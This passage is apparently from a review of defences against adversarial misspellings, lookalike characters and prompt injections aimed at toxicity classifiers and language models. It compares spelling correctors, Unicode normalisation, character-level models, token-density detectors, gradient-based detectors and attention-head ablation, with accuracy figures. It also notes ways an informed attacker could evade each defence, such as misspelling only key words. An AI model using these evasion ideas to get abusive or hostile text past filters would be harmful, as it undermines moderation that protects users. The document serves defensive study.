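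Chen and colleagues also showed that how well a defence works can depend heavily on the attacker. After they trained a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, on simple text attacks, standard injections succeeded only 2.2% of the time. But an attacker who could try up to 800 injections per task, using the results to improve the next ones, succeeded on 78.8% of tasks. Training on stronger text attacks, with a new loss function, cut this to 8.8% without a noticeable loss of ability on ordinary tasks.

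None of these experiments was about misspellings. The closest evidence on misspelled requests comes from Li, Wu and Liu, who added altered prompts to safety training. They found that the largest improvements came with many more refusals of harmless requests.

### Correcting the spelling first

Another approach is to repair the text before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small neural network to recover the intended words from misspelled film reviews. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. It uses these and the surrounding words to predict the correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

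The network needs a fallback for words outside its vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing these words on unchanged, running them through a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing them with "a". The table shows BERT's accuracy in their tests, with and without these defences, when the attacker could make one edit per review.

| Defence | No edit | Swap | Deletion | Insertion | Any type of edit |
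|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Correction, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Correction, second network | 89.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Correction, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 75.0% |

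Adversarial training barely helped because BERT learned the misspellings in its training data but remained vulnerable to misspellings of other words. With two edits of any type, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 24.6% with no defence and 68.0% with the best corrector.

In the bottom row, swaps do no damage because swapping two inner letters leaves the network's input for that word unchanged. Insertions and deletions do change the input, so some of them still succeed.

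The most accurate corrector wasn't the safest. On heavily misspelled reviews, the version with a second network got 6.9% of words wrong, while the version that falls back on "a" got 10.6% wrong. The second network can turn different misspellings of a rare word into different wrong words, so an attacker can look for one that misleads BERT, whereas the fallback to "a" gives the attacker only one result.

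In a test on whether two sentences meant the same thing, that fallback reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because it changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged caused no such drop. The fallback would probably also change dialect and slang, because a corrector trained on standard spelling may not recognise them. In a toxicity filter, it could even help the attacker by replacing an unfamiliar insult with "a".

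The attacker tested edits on the corrector and classifier together, which makes this a fairer test than most. But the rules favoured the corrector, because the attacker could not change a word's first or last letter or edit words of fewer than four letters. The corrector is a small network, so it should add little delay, but it would need retraining for each language.

### Replacing lookalike characters

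Unicode normalisation deals with disguised characters instead of wrong letters. Computers can store what looks like the same letter in several ways, and a filter may treat each as a different character. NFKC, a form defined in the Unicode standard, replaces many of these variants with the usual character. For example, it turns "ｉｄｉｏｔ", written in the wide letters designed for East Asian text, into "idiot".

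NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a", because they are different letters that look alike. A filter needs a separate table of lookalikes to catch this substitution, and applying the table to all text would corrupt Russian. Deleting invisible characters exposes words that someone has split with them, but Persian uses one of these characters in normal spelling. Some filters also remove accents, which turns the German "schön" ("beautiful") into "schon" ("already").

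Normalisation takes almost no time, and NFKC leaves most ordinary names and dialect spellings unchanged. However, it doesn't correct "idiiot" or "id1ot", which consist of ordinary characters, or rejoin Chinese characters that a writer has split into parts. An attacker who knows which characters the filter replaces can choose others.

### Models that read characters or bytes

When a model reads single characters or bytes, one wrong letter changes one input and leaves the rest intact, instead of breaking the word into unfamiliar tokens. The model also has no unknown words, so it can at least represent every name and dialect spelling.

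HotFlip and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues each easily misled a small model that read characters. Adding the spelling corrector raised accuracy under a one-edit attack only from 32.6% to 55.2%. Both models were old, and a large one trained on varied text might do better.

Reading characters also takes more computation. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, give the example of a 613-character English passage that GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts into 128 tokens. A character-level model would process 4.8 times as many inputs. In a standard language model, every input exchanges information with every other, and this step would take about 23 times as much computation. Byte-level models also need more inputs per character in some languages than in others, because the usual encoding stores an English letter in one byte, an Arabic letter in two and most Chinese characters in three.

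### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan use the tokeniser as a detector. Because tokenisers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, disguised text has fewer characters per token. The 613-character passage averages 613 / 128 = 4.8 characters per token. A Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet keeps the passage at 613 characters but raises the token count to 294, which lowers the average to 2.1. The threshold for GPT-4o's tokeniser is 2.92, so the detector accepts the original and flags the enciphered version.

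The test covered about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including reversed text and text with numbers in place of letters. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the method was at least 99.4% accurate on each type of disguise. The results imply that it wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of the ordinary prompts. The method adds almost no delay, since a language model has to tokenise the text anyway.

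The method works much less well on text with only a few misspellings. The passage would need at least 210 tokens, 82 more than it has, to fall below the threshold. If each misspelled word added two tokens, the writer would have to misspell 41 words.

For texts that are only partly disguised, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time. Suppose the tokeniser splits the last word of "you're an idiiot" into three pieces. The last five tokens then contain 13 characters, counting spaces, or 2.6 per token, which is low enough to raise an alarm. But a rare surname or dialect word that splits into three short pieces would also raise one. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example of this approach but no false alarm rate.

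Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic method can't reliably tell them from disguised text. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add GPT-2's tokeniser, which can identify these scripts because it handles them distinctively. They did not test disguised text in these scripts, and it may get through if the filter simply exempts the scripts. They also did not test an attacker who knew the threshold. Such an attacker could misspell only the words that matter and surround them with ordinary ones.

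### Checking the most influential words

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use gradients to detect attacks. Their program ranks the words in a text by the size of the gradient at each one. It then hides each of the top 20 words in turn and measures how far the model's vector for the whole text moves. On average, the vector moved about twice as far for attacked texts as for unaltered ones. A small neural network uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

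The detector was 89.5% to 96.8% accurate against an attack that misspells words, depending on the model and the type of text. Choosing words at random instead of using the gradient gave 78.1% to 93.6%. The gradient therefore helped, though apparently not by finding the misspelled words. Better rankings of the altered words went with better detection for attacks that replace whole words, but not for this one.

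These accuracies come from tests in which half the texts were attacks, whereas most messages on a real website are not. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks and the detector classifies both attacks and ordinary messages correctly 93% of the time, it will catch 93 attacks and raise 693 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms will be real. Tuck and Verma also didn't test whether innocent typos, names or dialect set off the detector, and their texts were all English reviews and news stories.

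The method needs access to the model's weights, and checking 20 words means running the model about 20 more times per text. Checking five words gave over 98% of the performance of checking 50, so an operator could check fewer words to reduce the delay. Detection also depends on the attacks used in training. The detector did poorly when it was trained on misspellings and then faced a sophisticated attack that replaces whole words. All the test attacks tried to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector might look for changes that also keep the vector stable.

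### Switching off an attention head

A language model's attention mechanism consists of many small components called heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked versions of BERT and RoBERTa that have 144 heads each. To find out which heads the attacks exploited, they set each head's output to zero in turn and ran the altered texts through the classifier again.

Switching off a single head raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 70.4 percentage points on the altered Jigsaw comments that had fooled it. Switching off the best single head in Llama Guard 2 raised its accuracy by 37.3 points on altered ToxiGen statements, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how this affected accuracy on unaltered text. The method needs no retraining and adds no delay.

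Switching off two heads lowers RoBERTa's accuracy, and the loss grows steeply as the share of toxic comments rises. The loss was only 0.6 points on ordinary Jigsaw comments, but about 92% of those were harmless.

| Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy lost on unaltered comments | Accuracy gained on altered comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
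| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

Both columns change at a nearly constant rate. If the trend continued to 100%, the classifier would lose about 41 points on unaltered toxic comments and gain almost nothing on altered ones. Switching off the heads therefore seems to make the classifier more lenient. It then correctly classifies harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but still misses nearly all the insults that the attack had hidden. Switching off the heads is therefore a poor defence against people trying to get abuse past a filter. Results for BERT on Jigsaw show the same pattern.

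Switching off heads did not have this problem on the machine-written statements in ToxiGen, but retraining worked better. Training on a mixture of clean and altered examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered statements to 58.9%, compared with 29.8% with two heads off, and did not lower its accuracy on clean text. The same retraining on Jigsaw lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean comments by 10.9 points. Training with gradient-based embedding noise was unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on altered comments reached 42.7% after three passes through the training data, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth.

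The benefit of switching off heads also varied with the group a text was about. On ToxiGen, the gain was as low as 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people but over 40 points for statements about Native Americans. All the texts were in English, and the experiments did not examine dialect.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga built their attacks against the complete classifiers, then switched off the heads. An attacker who knew about the defence could compute the gradients with those heads off, which might make the defence's gains much smaller.
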